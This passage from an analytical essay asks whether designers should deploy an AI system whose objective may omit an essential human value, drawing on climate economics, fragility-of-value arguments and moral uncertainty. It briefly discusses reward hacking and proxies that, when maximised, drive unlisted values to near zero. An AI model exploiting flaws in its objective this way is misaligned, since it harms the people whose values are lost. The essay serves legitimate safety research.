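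In the climate debate, Weitzman points out that the standard formula implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between consumption and higher temperatures, so growth in output can offset warming fairly easily. With an elasticity of ½ in the same kind of model, the recommended cuts in emissions are much deeper, even without any uncertainty.

### Putting a limit on marginal utility

Nordhaus also questions the utility function. If η is above 1 and zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even if that chance is 10^−1,000,000. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility is bounded, its expected value is finite even when the tail is fat. Depending on the bound, people may even have reason to pay more to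 avoid a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman accepts that a bound removes the infinity but replies that it leaves a large number that depends on where one puts the bound. In a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) also said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to their exact form.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, tests this reply with a utility function in which risk aversion falls to zero as consumption falls to zero. A parameter ν sets how tightly the function limits marginal utility. In one example with a fat tail, expected marginal utility falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, but changes little as ν rises further. Weitzman is therefore right only when the bound is loose. Conte and Kelly note that some estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative, so the evidence does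 not yet show which case applies.

Millner also distinguishes valuing a risk from choosing between policies. If utility is bounded and one policy is better than another, events rarer than some threshold probability cannot reverse the ranking. The bound can be a very large negative number, but the lower it is, the rarer an event must be before one can safely ignore it.

Even if each person's utility has a lower limit, society's total welfare may not. Suppose a person's utility is −(0.1 + C)^−φ, where C is consumption as a share of its present level and φ measures aversion to low consumption, which differs between people. Each person's utility cannot fall below −10^φ, but no single limit holds for everyone because φ can be arbitrarily large. If the share of people with each φ falls in proportion to e^−φ, Millner's formula makes total welfare minus infinity once consumption drops to about 27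 per cent of its present level. The total would be finite in a finite population, but the few people with the highest φ could still dominate it.

A catastrophe on this scale would also change how many people are alive. Millner argues that both Weitzman and the theorem's critics implicitly judge such outcomes by the average utility of the survivors. Millner prefers to count each life by how far its utility exceeds a fixed critical level, which gives catastrophes less weight.

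### Safe assets and second chances

An infinite price for the first guaranteed unit need not justify an unlimited sacrifice. *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) shows that where Weitzman's measure applies, society should devote only a finite amount of resources to protection. Suppose people can store a tenth of today's consumption with certainty for the future. Future consumption then cannot fall below 0.1, so if η is 2, marginal utility cannot exceed 100. Once people have stored that much, further units have a finite price. Conte and Kelly report a related result by the economist Larry Karp, that society would never transfer more than half of its consumption to the future in this way.

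Millner doubts that climate policy offers any such safe asset. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely, but it does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of consumption. Suppose the probability density of warming falls as T^−g and consumption falls as T^−γ at high temperatures. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If g and γ are both 2, η must be below 1.5. Weitzman later estimated a steeper damage function, with a γ of about 6.7, which lowers that limit to 1.15. Cutting emissions helps if it raises g enough. If no affordable policy raises it enough, the original difficulty also affects the choice of policy. Nordhaus argues that if nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they are the same under every option and should not affect the choice.

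Nordhaus also expects people to learn about the climate and change course in time. Weitzman replies that about 35 per cent of the carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years, and about 20 per cent after 1,000. Several later models in Conte and Kelly's survey support Nordhaus on this point, because planners in them learn quickly about feedbacks that raise temperatures quickly, and slower feedbacks leave more time to respond.

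Whether the expected loss is infinite may not matter much in practice. According to Conte and Kelly, eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4 per cent of world output in one leading climate model. Any analysis that justifies spending that much therefore supports zero emissions, just as an infinite expected loss would. One study in their survey finds that eliminating warming would be worth 10 per cent of consumption a year if consumption cannot fall below 0.5 per cent of its current level. Another finds that it would be worth only 3 to 5 per cent if warming cannot exceed a limit of between 20 and 50°C, but it assumes that 11°C of warming would reduce output by just 20 per cent.

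### From climate to omitted values

Weitzman imagines a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model, and argues that policy should favour the fat-tailed one because wrongly dismissing it would do more harm than wrongly dismissing the other. The break-even credence applies the same reasoning to an omitted value, and neither argument requires an infinite loss.

Gollier's result also carries over, but it concerns the price of one more unit, and designers need to know the total loss. In the earlier two-good example, the logarithmic hypothesis (β = 1) implies that cutting the omitted good y to one millionth of a unit causes a loss of 6.2. If β is instead equally likely to be 0 or 2, the same cut causes a gain of 0.25 under the substitutes hypothesis (β = 0) and a loss of 250,000 under the reciprocal hypothesis (β = 2), so the expected loss is about 125,000. Designers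 who used the average β of 1 would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of about 20,000.

With bounded utility functions, the error is in the opposite direction. The square-root hypothesis, with a β of 1, and the bounded function 4xy/(x + y), with a β of 2, both give a loss of about 1. Even odds between 4xy/(x + y) and substitution give an expected loss of about 0.4. One more unit of y would still be more valuable on average under the uncertainty, but the total loss is smaller because substitution, which has half the credence, gives a gain.

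Gollier's infinite price is less of a concern for omitted values. It arises only if β has no upper limit and consumption can grow without limit relative to the natural service. If resources are finite and the service cannot fall below some level above zero, the ratio of consumption to the service has a maximum, and bell-curve beliefs about β then give a very large but finite price.

Omitted values differ from climate change mainly in what is uncertain. Most of the climate debate is about the probability of ruin, which everyone considers small. But on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, an omitted value is expected to be depleted, and the uncertainty is about how much that matters. Evidence that extreme warming is unlikely therefore has no direct counterpart for omitted values. The nearest equivalent to a maximum temperature is a high minimum level of the omitted value.

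Designers can also leave a system off, an option that climate policy lacks because emissions already in the atmosphere will go on warming the planet. A system that nobody has switched on has not yet depleted anything, so leaving it off spares even the values that nobody thought to list. Horowitz and Lange's safe asset would here be a guaranteed reserve of the omitted good, which is harder to arrange because designers cannot set aside a good they have not identified. They might instead keep part of the world's resources out of the system's reach.

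Weitzman expected fat tails because it is difficult to estimate how often rare disasters happen. That difficulty gives no reason to think that any particular human value is irreplaceable. To judge whether a value is irreplaceable, designers need evidence about what people care about and what they would accept in exchange for it.

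## How likely is it that an omitted value is essential?

In the earlier two-good example, the break-even credence was 20 per cent if the loss has a limit and one in a million if it grows very steeply. Designers need to know roughly how likely it is that an omitted value is essential, so that they can compare that probability with these thresholds. Arguments for a high probability rely mainly on imagined worlds that lack one good, while arguments for a low one rely mainly on the trades people make in this world.

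### Worlds with one value missing

In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. One mind lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky judges all these futures dull or worthless.

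Yudkowsky claims only that more than one value is essential, and explicitly says that some losses would leave other value intact. A companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and argues that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. This is a weaker claim than that all of it would be lost, since other goods might still make up for a loss of 90 per cent.

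An objective that omits many values can easily omit an essential one, even if few values are essential. If three of 100 values are essential and an objective omits ten at random, the chance that it omits at least one of the three is 27 per cent. Real omissions are not random, because designers are unlikely to forget the values that everyone names first but tend to leave out what they cannot measure. That could include consciousness, since there is no agreed way to measure it.

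Consciousness is also the most convincing of Yudkowsky's examples. If beauty and discovery are worth nothing unless someone experiences them, no amount of either can replace experience. (Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether a mind could make discoveries without consciousness.) Boredom is a more doubtful example, because someone who thinks pleasure is good wherever it occurs could count a billion repetitions of a wonderful experience as a billion good things.

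How likely someone thinks it is that autonomy is essential depends partly on which theory of wellbeing they find plausible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, illustrates this with a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If autonomy and achievement are good in themselves, this future may lose almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, a future of rich, striving lives would be wasteful, because the same resources could have supported more bliss.

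People who are alike in most other ways disagree about which values are essential. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering. The two groups share habits of thought and even blogging communities, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians seek bliss while negative utilitarians seek nothingness. A designer who takes both views seriously cannot be certain that happiness is essential.

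These thought experiments also tend to compare a future with the best one attainable. A galaxy that replays one wonderful experience may be far worse than that and still better than the world today. Forethought's scale similarly sets extinction at 0 and an exceptionally good future at 1, so a future scored at 0.03 could be better or worse than the status quo. A designer deciding whether to switch on a system needs to know whether the resulting future would be better than the status quo.

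### Value as a product

Forethought suggests that one flaw could ruin a future because value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In its toy model, each of N factors gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, and the future's value is the product of the scores. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected value is 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. One bad score is enough to ruin a future even if the rest are high. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02.

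Forethought's product makes every factor essential, but its expected value of 0.03 is a poor measure of how essential the factors are. The constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 1 gives the fifth root of that product. The root ranks all futures in the same order and keeps every factor essential, but its expected value is (5/6)⁵, or about 0.40. If all five factors always had the same score instead of being independent, the expected product would be about 0.17. The worst value is zero in every version, although Forethought finds a meaningful lower limit on value implausible.

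The model assumes that value is a product, so evidence for this has to come from elsewhere. Forethought uses the example of individual wellbeing. Someone may have good relationships, material comfort and everything else that makes a life go well, but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. Their wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, and it suggests that friends and money are poor substitutes for health. But a median life is far from worthless, whereas a product would give this life the lowest possible value if health were essential and the illness had destroyed all of it. The example therefore supports limited substitution, at least over the range of health that people experience, but doesn't show what happens when no health is left.

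Forethought also notes that wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied together to produce it. This is weaker evidence, because the causes of wealth may not combine in the same way as the ingredients of a good life.

### What people accept in exchange

People trade many goods that they might call priceless. Environmental economists study such trades by asking richer and poorer households what they would pay for cleaner air or a protected wetland. Comparing the answers gives an estimate of the income elasticity, which is β in Gollier's model. If a household with 10 per cent more income offers 5 per cent more for the wetland, the income elasticity is about ½ and the elasticity of substitution is about 2.

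Surveys of this kind have generally found income elasticities below 1, which imply an elasticity of substitution of about 2 on average. On that evidence, most of the environmental goods in the surveys are replaceable. Studies of how people vote on environmental measures have found income elasticities of 1 or more, which would make such goods essential. The results may differ because the design of the surveys weakens the effect of income on the answers. The surveys may also overstate how replaceable nature is as a whole, because they cover the services that are easiest to describe and price.

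Asking what compensation people would demand for a loss reveals more about substitutability than asking what they would pay to prevent it. Suppose people have 10 units each of x and y, value them equally, and face a fall in y to 1. They would pay up to 9 units of x to prevent the fall whatever the elasticity of substitution, because losing 9 units of either good is equally bad. The compensation they would demand for accepting the fall does depend on the elasticity. It is 9 units of x if the goods are perfect substitutes and 90 if the elasticity is 1, while no amount is enough if the elasticity is ½.

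Even an accurate estimate may hold only near today's levels. Suppose people need at least 1 unit of y, such as clean water, and nothing compensates them for having less. Above that minimum, true utility is (½√x + ½√(y − 1))². The table compares this with the same function without the minimum, which has an elasticity of 2 everywhere. In both cases x stays at 10, and the price is the amount of x people would give up per unit of y for a small increase in y.

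| Level of y | Price of y, no minimum | Price of y, minimum of 1 | Elasticity, minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 3.02 | 10.0 | 0.35 |
| 1.01 | 3.15 | 31.6 | 0.08 |

We could hardly distinguish these functions by surveying people who have 10 units of y, yet y is essential under one and replaceable under the other. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a low credence, because a system that maximises its proxy pushes omitted values towards their floors, and nobody has surveyed people at those levels.

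Trades between money and the risk of death have a similar limitation. Someone whose choices imply a value of $10 million per statistical life would probably not accept that sum in return for certain death, since they would not be alive to spend it. So staying alive can be essential even to people who accept small risks to their lives every day. These trades do limit the size of the loss. If someone who maximises expected utility accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for some gain, death can be at most 9,999 times as bad for them as the gain is good.

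The philosopher Larry Temkin argued that if people accept risks of small losses in exchange for chances of small improvements, they must also accept risks of huge losses for such chances. His argument assumes that their preferences are transitive and that they treat equally good options as interchangeable. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) find a flaw in Temkin's proof and give a better one, but warn that it is harder to say what conclusion to draw.

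The result restricts the loss from omitted values less than it seems to. Suppose a good disappears in six steps. The first step is ten times as bad as some small improvement is good, and each later step is ten times as bad as the one before. Someone who accepts a small enough risk of each step must, to be consistent, accept some risk of all six in return for the improvement, but that risk has to be below one in a million. For this person, the loss can't be infinite, but it can still be as steep as the one in the reciprocal hypothesis.

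Some people refuse to name any price for a good, but a good can be essential without prompting that response. At an elasticity of 1, someone with 10 units each of x and y would give up one unit of y for about 1.1 units of x, and would refuse every offer only if it meant giving up all their remaining y. A person who refuses all compensation for a small loss either gives the good absolute priority or is not reporting an exchange rate. In the second case, they may think that the polluter should pay, distrust the agency behind the survey, or find the question offensive.

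Researchers can ask people why they refused, or look at whether they make similar trades in daily life. Neither check is conclusive, since people may not know their own reasons and may act against their values. Analysts who drop every refusal as a protest will overstate how substitutable the good is if some refusals were sincere, while those who treat every refusal as sincere will make it look more essential than it is. The problem is worst for questions about compensation, which would otherwise be the most informative.

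### Values that an objective captures badly

All this evidence is about what people would lose if an objective left a value out, but many developers no longer write the whole objective by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of a model's outputs, and a neural network learns to predict their choices. If people dislike repetitive answers, the network can learn this even though nobody listed boredom as a value. An objective learned this way may omit few values completely, though it may capture many of them imperfectly.

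Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares human values with human faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so one could call faces fragile too, but image generators trained on photographs do not tend to leave out the nose. Defenders of the fragility thesis reply that a generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser would look for the image that scores highest on its learned standard of what is face-like, and that image might not look like a face at all. This reply leaves Grace's point about learning largely intact, because it places the danger in how hard the system searches rather than in what it has learned.

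*Formalizing the fragility of values* also disputes the general thesis. Some tiny changes to an objective are disastrous, such as putting a minus sign in front of it, but small changes usually have small effects. The two-good example supports this when the proxy has the same logarithmic form as true utility. Suppose true utility is ½ ln x + ½ ln y and the proxy is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y. A system that maximises the proxy splits the unit of resources 60 to 40, a loss of only 0.02 compared with an equal split. Even if the proxy gives ln y a weight of 0.01, y stays at 0.01 and the loss is 1.6, compared with 6.2 when the proxy omits y and the system reduces it to one millionth.

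A proxy with the wrong shape gives no such protection. Maximising 0.51x + 0.49y puts the whole unit into x, because this proxy treats the goods as perfect substitutes and gives x slightly more weight. So y goes to zero, even though the proxy includes both goods and its weights are almost right. Designers can easily end up with a proxy like this. In Neth's example, people know that true utility is a weighted sum but don't know the weights, so they add the attributes together. For an essential value, getting the substitutability right can matter more than getting the weight right.

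Cross and colleagues, at Dovetail Research, prove a general version of this. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for any point on the frontier, including the one people like least, there is a proxy that rises with every valued attribute and is highest at that point. Listing every value therefore guarantees only that the system moves toward the frontier. The system can reach the worst of all feasible states only if the feasible region has an unusual shape, in which no other state has less of some attribute than the worst one without having more of another.

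Testing a proxy on sampled states also doesn't guarantee that it is safe to maximise. Suppose designers know that a proxy rarely differs from true utility by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues show that, however strict the test, some proxy would pass it and still be highest in the state that people consider worst. They construct this proxy by adding a spike to true utility at the worst state, narrow enough that the test allows it. Limiting the error in every state would be safer, because if the proxy is never more than α away from true utility, maximising it loses at most 2α of true utility compared with the best attainable state. But designers can't check every state in practice.

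Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as unnatural, and this proof also does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the abstract computer used to describe it. One can make the probability of a given function as large or small as one likes by choosing a different computer.

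A proxy can also fail by valuing something too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward both an end and, to some extent, a means to it. In its main example, the end has a large reward, but pursuing it commits the system to a very long time in a state that earns little. Staying at the means earns, on average, a twentieth of the large reward at each step, so a system that maximises its average reward stays there instead of pursuing the end, even though the error in the proxy is small and the objective still includes the end.

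Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, even if it learned the objective from human choices. To prevent this through the objective alone, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix the objective. But they consider scenarios in which optimising an arbitrary objective leaves almost nothing that people value, while random behaviour does little harm. This premise is close to the fragility thesis, so the result shows what would follow from fragility but adds little independent evidence for it.

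A learned objective will almost certainly capture some values badly, but it is much less certain that it will treat an essential one as worthless or fully replaceable. A sceptical argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Some people infer from the difficulty of aligning AI systems that misaligned systems would permanently disempower humanity. According to the sceptical argument, this inference works only if "misaligned" means something much stronger than having imperfect values.

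Designers therefore also need to estimate the probability that the objective fails to protect the value. If the gain is the same whenever no essential value is lost, the break-even credence applies to the chance that the value is both essential and unprotected. Suppose designers think a value is 10 per cent likely to be essential and that, if it is, their objective is 20 per cent likely to leave it unprotected. The chance of both is 2 per cent. In the two-good example, that is below the thresholds of 20 per cent for the square-root hypothesis and 3.9 per cent for the logarithmic one, but 20,000 times the threshold for the reciprocal one.

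## How can losses be compared across rival accounts of human values?

The break-even credences of 20 per cent, 3.9 per cent and one in a million come from weighing the gain if goods are substitutes against the loss if one of them is essential. This comparison tacitly assumes that both are measured in the same unit, but the hypotheses are rival accounts of what people value, and each has its own utility function with its own unit.

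People's choices among gambles reveal only the ratios between differences in utility. For example, if someone finds B for certain exactly as good as even odds of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C in utility. Multiplying the whole utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves every choice unchanged, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The constant doesn't affect p*, which depends only on changes from the status quo, but the multiple does. Asking people about more gambles would not reveal the multiple, since a hypothesis predicts the same choices whatever its multiple. Economists have a similar problem in comparing the strength of two people's preferences.

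### Rescaling one hypothesis

Suppose designers multiply the utility function of the hypothesis on which the value is essential by k, and leave the other alone. The break-even credence becomes

p* = G/(G + kL)

In the earlier two-good example, G is 0.25 and the system reduces y to one millionth of a unit. If k is one thousandth, the loss under the reciprocal hypothesis falls from 250,000 to 250, and p* rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Under the logarithmic hypothesis, the same change raises p* from 3.9 to 98 per cent, so someone with a credence of 5 per cent would now run the system instead of leaving it off, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

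Shrinking a hypothesis does not stop an unlimited loss from eventually dominating. If L grows without limit, so does kL for any positive k, and p* still approaches zero as long as G is limited. Under the reciprocal hypothesis, a thousandfold shrinkage means that y has to fall a thousand times further, to one billionth, before p* is again one in a million. Under the logarithmic hypothesis, y would have to fall to about 10^−5,400 for p* to return to 3.9 per cent, which is physically impossible. The scale can therefore determine whether the loss dominates at any level of y that a real system might reach.

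Designers can ask how wrong their scale would have to be to change the decision. Suppose they give 95 per cent credence to substitution and 5 per cent to a rival hypothesis. If the rival is the reciprocal hypothesis, they would have to divide its scale by about 53,000 before running the system looked worthwhile. If it is the logarithmic hypothesis, reducing its scale by a quarter is enough. If it is the square-root hypothesis, running the system already looks worthwhile, and they would have to increase its scale almost fivefold before leaving the system off looked better.

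### Choosing a common scale

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given moral theory, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence. The expected-loss argument has the same form, with hypotheses about human values in place of moral theories. Both need a common scale, and the table shows p* for three ways of choosing one. The last two columns cover every division of the unit of resources that gives each good at least one millionth.

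| Hypothesis | Matching at the status quo | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 20% | 33% | 28% |
| Logarithmic | 3.9% | 33% | 11% |
| Reciprocal | 0.0001% | 33% | 0.24% |

A designer with 5 per cent credence in the reciprocal hypothesis would therefore run the system if using the equal-range method, but leave it off if using either of the other two. For the logarithmic hypothesis, the designer would leave it off only if matching at the status quo.

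Equal range, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, treats the distance between the best and worst options as the same under every theory. All three hypotheses in the table have the same best option, an equal split, and the same worst one, so they all get the same threshold. The method fails if y has no floor and utility is unbounded below, because the range is then infinite. Even with a floor, it has the odd result that a hypothesis can lose influence because something worse has become possible. If y could fall to one billionth but the system still stopped at one millionth, the reciprocal loss would be only a thousandth of the range, and p* would be 99.8 per cent.

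MacAskill and colleagues object that equal range depends only on the extremes. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that sorts nearly all acts into permissible and forbidden. Equal range makes one forbidden lie as bad as that agony, so this person should not lie even to save their family from a murderer.

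For theories that cannot be compared directly, they recommend equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. This takes account of the options between the best and worst. It also works for some functions that are unbounded below, provided extreme values are rare enough. If y has no floor, the logarithmic hypothesis still has finite variance, but the reciprocal one does not, so the method cannot be applied to it.

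Equal variance also requires a decision about how much weight each option gets. Otherwise, describing one option as two would change the result. MacAskill and colleagues suggest assigning every option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size, but the result can depend heavily on the sizes chosen. Suppose the options are all the divisions between an equal split and one that leaves a millionth for y. For the reciprocal hypothesis, p* is 0.5 per cent if equal-sized ranges of y have equal weight, but 50 per cent if each tenfold cut in y has equal weight.

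Both methods aim to give theories an equal say, but this can hide real differences in what is at stake. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises taking it easy. Much more seems to be at stake if Singer is right, but equalising the theories removes that difference. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about a utilitarian who begins to care about animals as well as humans. Equal range makes existing values less important when a new one is added, so in their example the value of 100 humans falls to a fifth of what it was, merely because 800 animals now count too.

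Matching at the status quo avoids this problem. It assumes that some small change, such as the small increase in x in the two-good example, is worth the same under every hypothesis. It works for functions that are unbounded below because it uses only their slope at the starting point. However, it is difficult to decide which change to match, and the choice affects p*. If designers match a small increase in y instead, p* becomes 33 per cent for the square-root hypothesis, 7.4 per cent for the logarithmic and two in a million for the reciprocal. If they match a small increase in y after y has fallen to 0.1, the reciprocal figure becomes one in 20,000.

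Designers also cannot match the hypotheses everywhere at once. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories may treat saving two similar people as twice as good as saving one, but this doesn't fix a single exchange rate between their units. If each person would live another nine years, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units when they are 16 years old and nearly twice as many when they are 64. Designers have a reason to match the hypotheses at the status quo, because people's exchange rates are easiest to observe there, but they must still decide which exchange rate the hypotheses should share.

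When a theory treats one good as infinitely more important than another, the choice of which value to match across theories can determine what a person should do. In another of their examples, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a little credence in a theory on which no number of lives justifies lying. If the value of a life is set equal in both theories, a lie is infinitely bad under the second theory, and Doug should not lie. If the badness of a lie is set equal instead, lives are infinitely important under utilitarianism, and Doug should lie, a reversal that no finite rescaling could produce.

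MacAskill and colleagues believe that many theories share a universal scale. They treat choiceworthiness as a property of an option, roughly as mass is a property of an object. Just as everything in the world could have had twice its mass, two theories could recommend exactly the same choices while everything matters twice as much under one of them. They call that theory an amplified version of the other. Comparing two hypotheses then means asking how much credence each amplified version deserves.

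A universal scale can handle unbounded functions, but someone has to work out where each hypothesis belongs on it. Baker points out that a theory and its amplified versions give the same verdicts for the same reasons, which leaves little except intuition for choosing between them. If credence is spread over several versions, the largest also has a disproportionate effect on the average loss. If designers give 1 per cent of their credence in the square-root hypothesis to a version a thousand times larger, the hypothesis's average loss rises elevenfold and p* falls from 20 to 2.2 per cent. Giving the same 1 per cent to a version a thousand times smaller hardly changes p*.

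### Acting on the most credible theory

Some philosophers prefer to avoid a common scale. The simplest way to do so is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Designers with a credence of 95 per cent in substitution and 5 per cent in an essential value would maximise the proxy, however large the possible loss. An obvious objection is that this ignores the stakes, but Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that saying more is at stake under one theory than another already assumes a common scale.

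The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the designers' 95 per cent is spread evenly over 20 versions of substitution that assign different weights to the omitted good. Each version then has a credence of 4.75 per cent, so the essential hypothesis, at 5 per cent, becomes the favourite. Gustafsson suggests counting two versions as one theory only if a person is certain never to face a choice where the two versions favour different options. That would keep most of these versions separate.

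Gustafsson's own objection does not require a common scale. Suppose designers have equal credence in two hypotheses and are waiting for a study that will raise their credence in one of them to 60 per cent. They will then choose between a cautious design, worth 4 under either hypothesis, and a bold one, worth 5 under the hypothesis that the study favours and 1 under the other. If they follow My Favourite Theory, they will always choose the bold design. If the first hypothesis is true, the study has a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, so the expected value of this policy is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, compared with 4 for the cautious design. The same calculation applies if the second hypothesis is true, so the policy has a lower expected value whichever hypothesis is right. Gustafsson shows that equalising the variance leads to the same problem.

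### Parliaments and bargains

A moral parliament gives each theory imaginary delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. As Baker describes it, the delegates debate and bargain, and the person follows their decisions. A 5 per cent credence in an essential value would produce five delegates out of a hundred. They would lose a simple majority vote, and the system would run. But if delegates can trade votes, the five could support the majority on other issues in return for a guaranteed minimum of y. Keeping y at 0.01 would reduce the majority's possible gain of 0.25 by only 0.005. The outcome therefore depends on the voting rules and the other issues on the agenda. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call the proposal underdeveloped.

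Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a precise rule based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It begins with a disagreement point, the outcome if imaginary representatives of the theories fail to agree. For each option, one calculates how much better it is than the disagreement point under each theory, raises each improvement to the power of that theory's credence, and multiplies the results. With a credence of 5 per cent in an essential value, this gives

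(improvement if substitutes)^0.95 × (improvement if essential)^0.05

The best option has the highest product of scores across the hypotheses. Dividing every score under the second hypothesis by a thousand multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the choice stays the same.

The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, though, and no choice of it is clearly correct. One candidate is a hypothetical outcome that is as bad under each theory as that theory's worst option. If the designers can only run the system fully or leave it off, they would then draw lots under the rule, with a 95 per cent chance of running it. Another candidate is doing nothing. In the two-good example, no change from the equal split would be an improvement if y is essential, so the representative of that hypothesis would refuse every proposal. The system would stay off even if the designers' credence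 in that hypothesis were one in a billion.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that bargaining's verdict depends on whether one considers choices separately or together. In their example, someone has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices, one far more important under the first theory and the other far more important under the second. Bargaining recommends a coin toss for each choice if they are considered separately, but if they are considered together, it tends to settle each by the theory under which it matters more. Designers deciding about an AI system could therefore get a different answer just by bundling that decision with others. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

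Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory's representative a share of resources equal to the credence in that theory. Representatives can make any trade that benefits both sides. If they cannot agree, each spends its own share. In the two-good example, the representative of the essential hypothesis would spend its 5 per cent on y, and the other would spend its 95 per cent on x. No trade would help both, because more of one good means less of the other.

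The next table compares the rules when designers give 95 per cent credence to substitution and 5 per cent to the reciprocal hypothesis, and can stop the system at any level of y. The last two columns use the scale matched at the status quo.

| Rule | Final level of y | Gain if substitutes | Loss if reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | One millionth | 0.25 | 250,000 |
| Bargaining, worst-case disagreement point | 0.00016 | 0.2499 | 1,500 |
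| Expected utility, equal range | 0.00023 | 0.2499 | 1,100 |
| Expected utility, equal variance | 0.0033 | 0.248 | 75 |
| Proportional shares | 0.05 | 0.225 | 4.3 |
| Expected utility, matching at the status quo | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Bargaining, doing nothing as disagreement point | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the system can be stopped early, every rule except My Favourite Theory avoids more than 99 per cent of the largest loss. Even equal range, which favours running the system when the only alternative is leaving it off, stops it while y is still more than 200 times its floor. The rules still differ widely in how much more of y they protect.

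Proportional shares protect a moderate amount without needing a common scale, but the amount depends only on credence. If the essential hypothesis is the square-root one, under which the loss can't exceed 1, the reserved share is still 0.05, whereas maximising expected utility with scales matched at the status quo would lower the final level of y from 0.16 to about 0.011. If people need at least 0.1 of y to benefit from it, a reserve of 0.05 gives up a tenth of the gain without benefiting them.

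## Is it fanatical to let an unlikely huge loss decide?

Designers sometimes have to choose between running a system fully and leaving it off. If they maximise expected utility with scales matched at the status quo, a credence of two in a million in the reciprocal hypothesis is enough to keep the system off. They would give up an almost certain gain to avoid an extremely unlikely loss. Many philosophers find this kind of reasoning fanatical.

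People often let an unlikely loss decide an everyday choice, and this doesn't seem strange. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID-19. She skips her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather, although she knows the sacrifice is probably pointless. Fanaticism is the view that such reasoning holds however small the probability, as long as the possible gain or loss is large enough.

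Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism about gains as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. Russell also states the mirror image, negative fanaticism, in which some finite loss is so large that even a tiny chance of it is worse than a smaller loss for certain. People can accept one without the other. Under the reciprocal hypothesis, utility never rises above zero but can fall without limit, so someone who maximises expected utility is fanatical about losses but not about gains.

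### A chain of small trades

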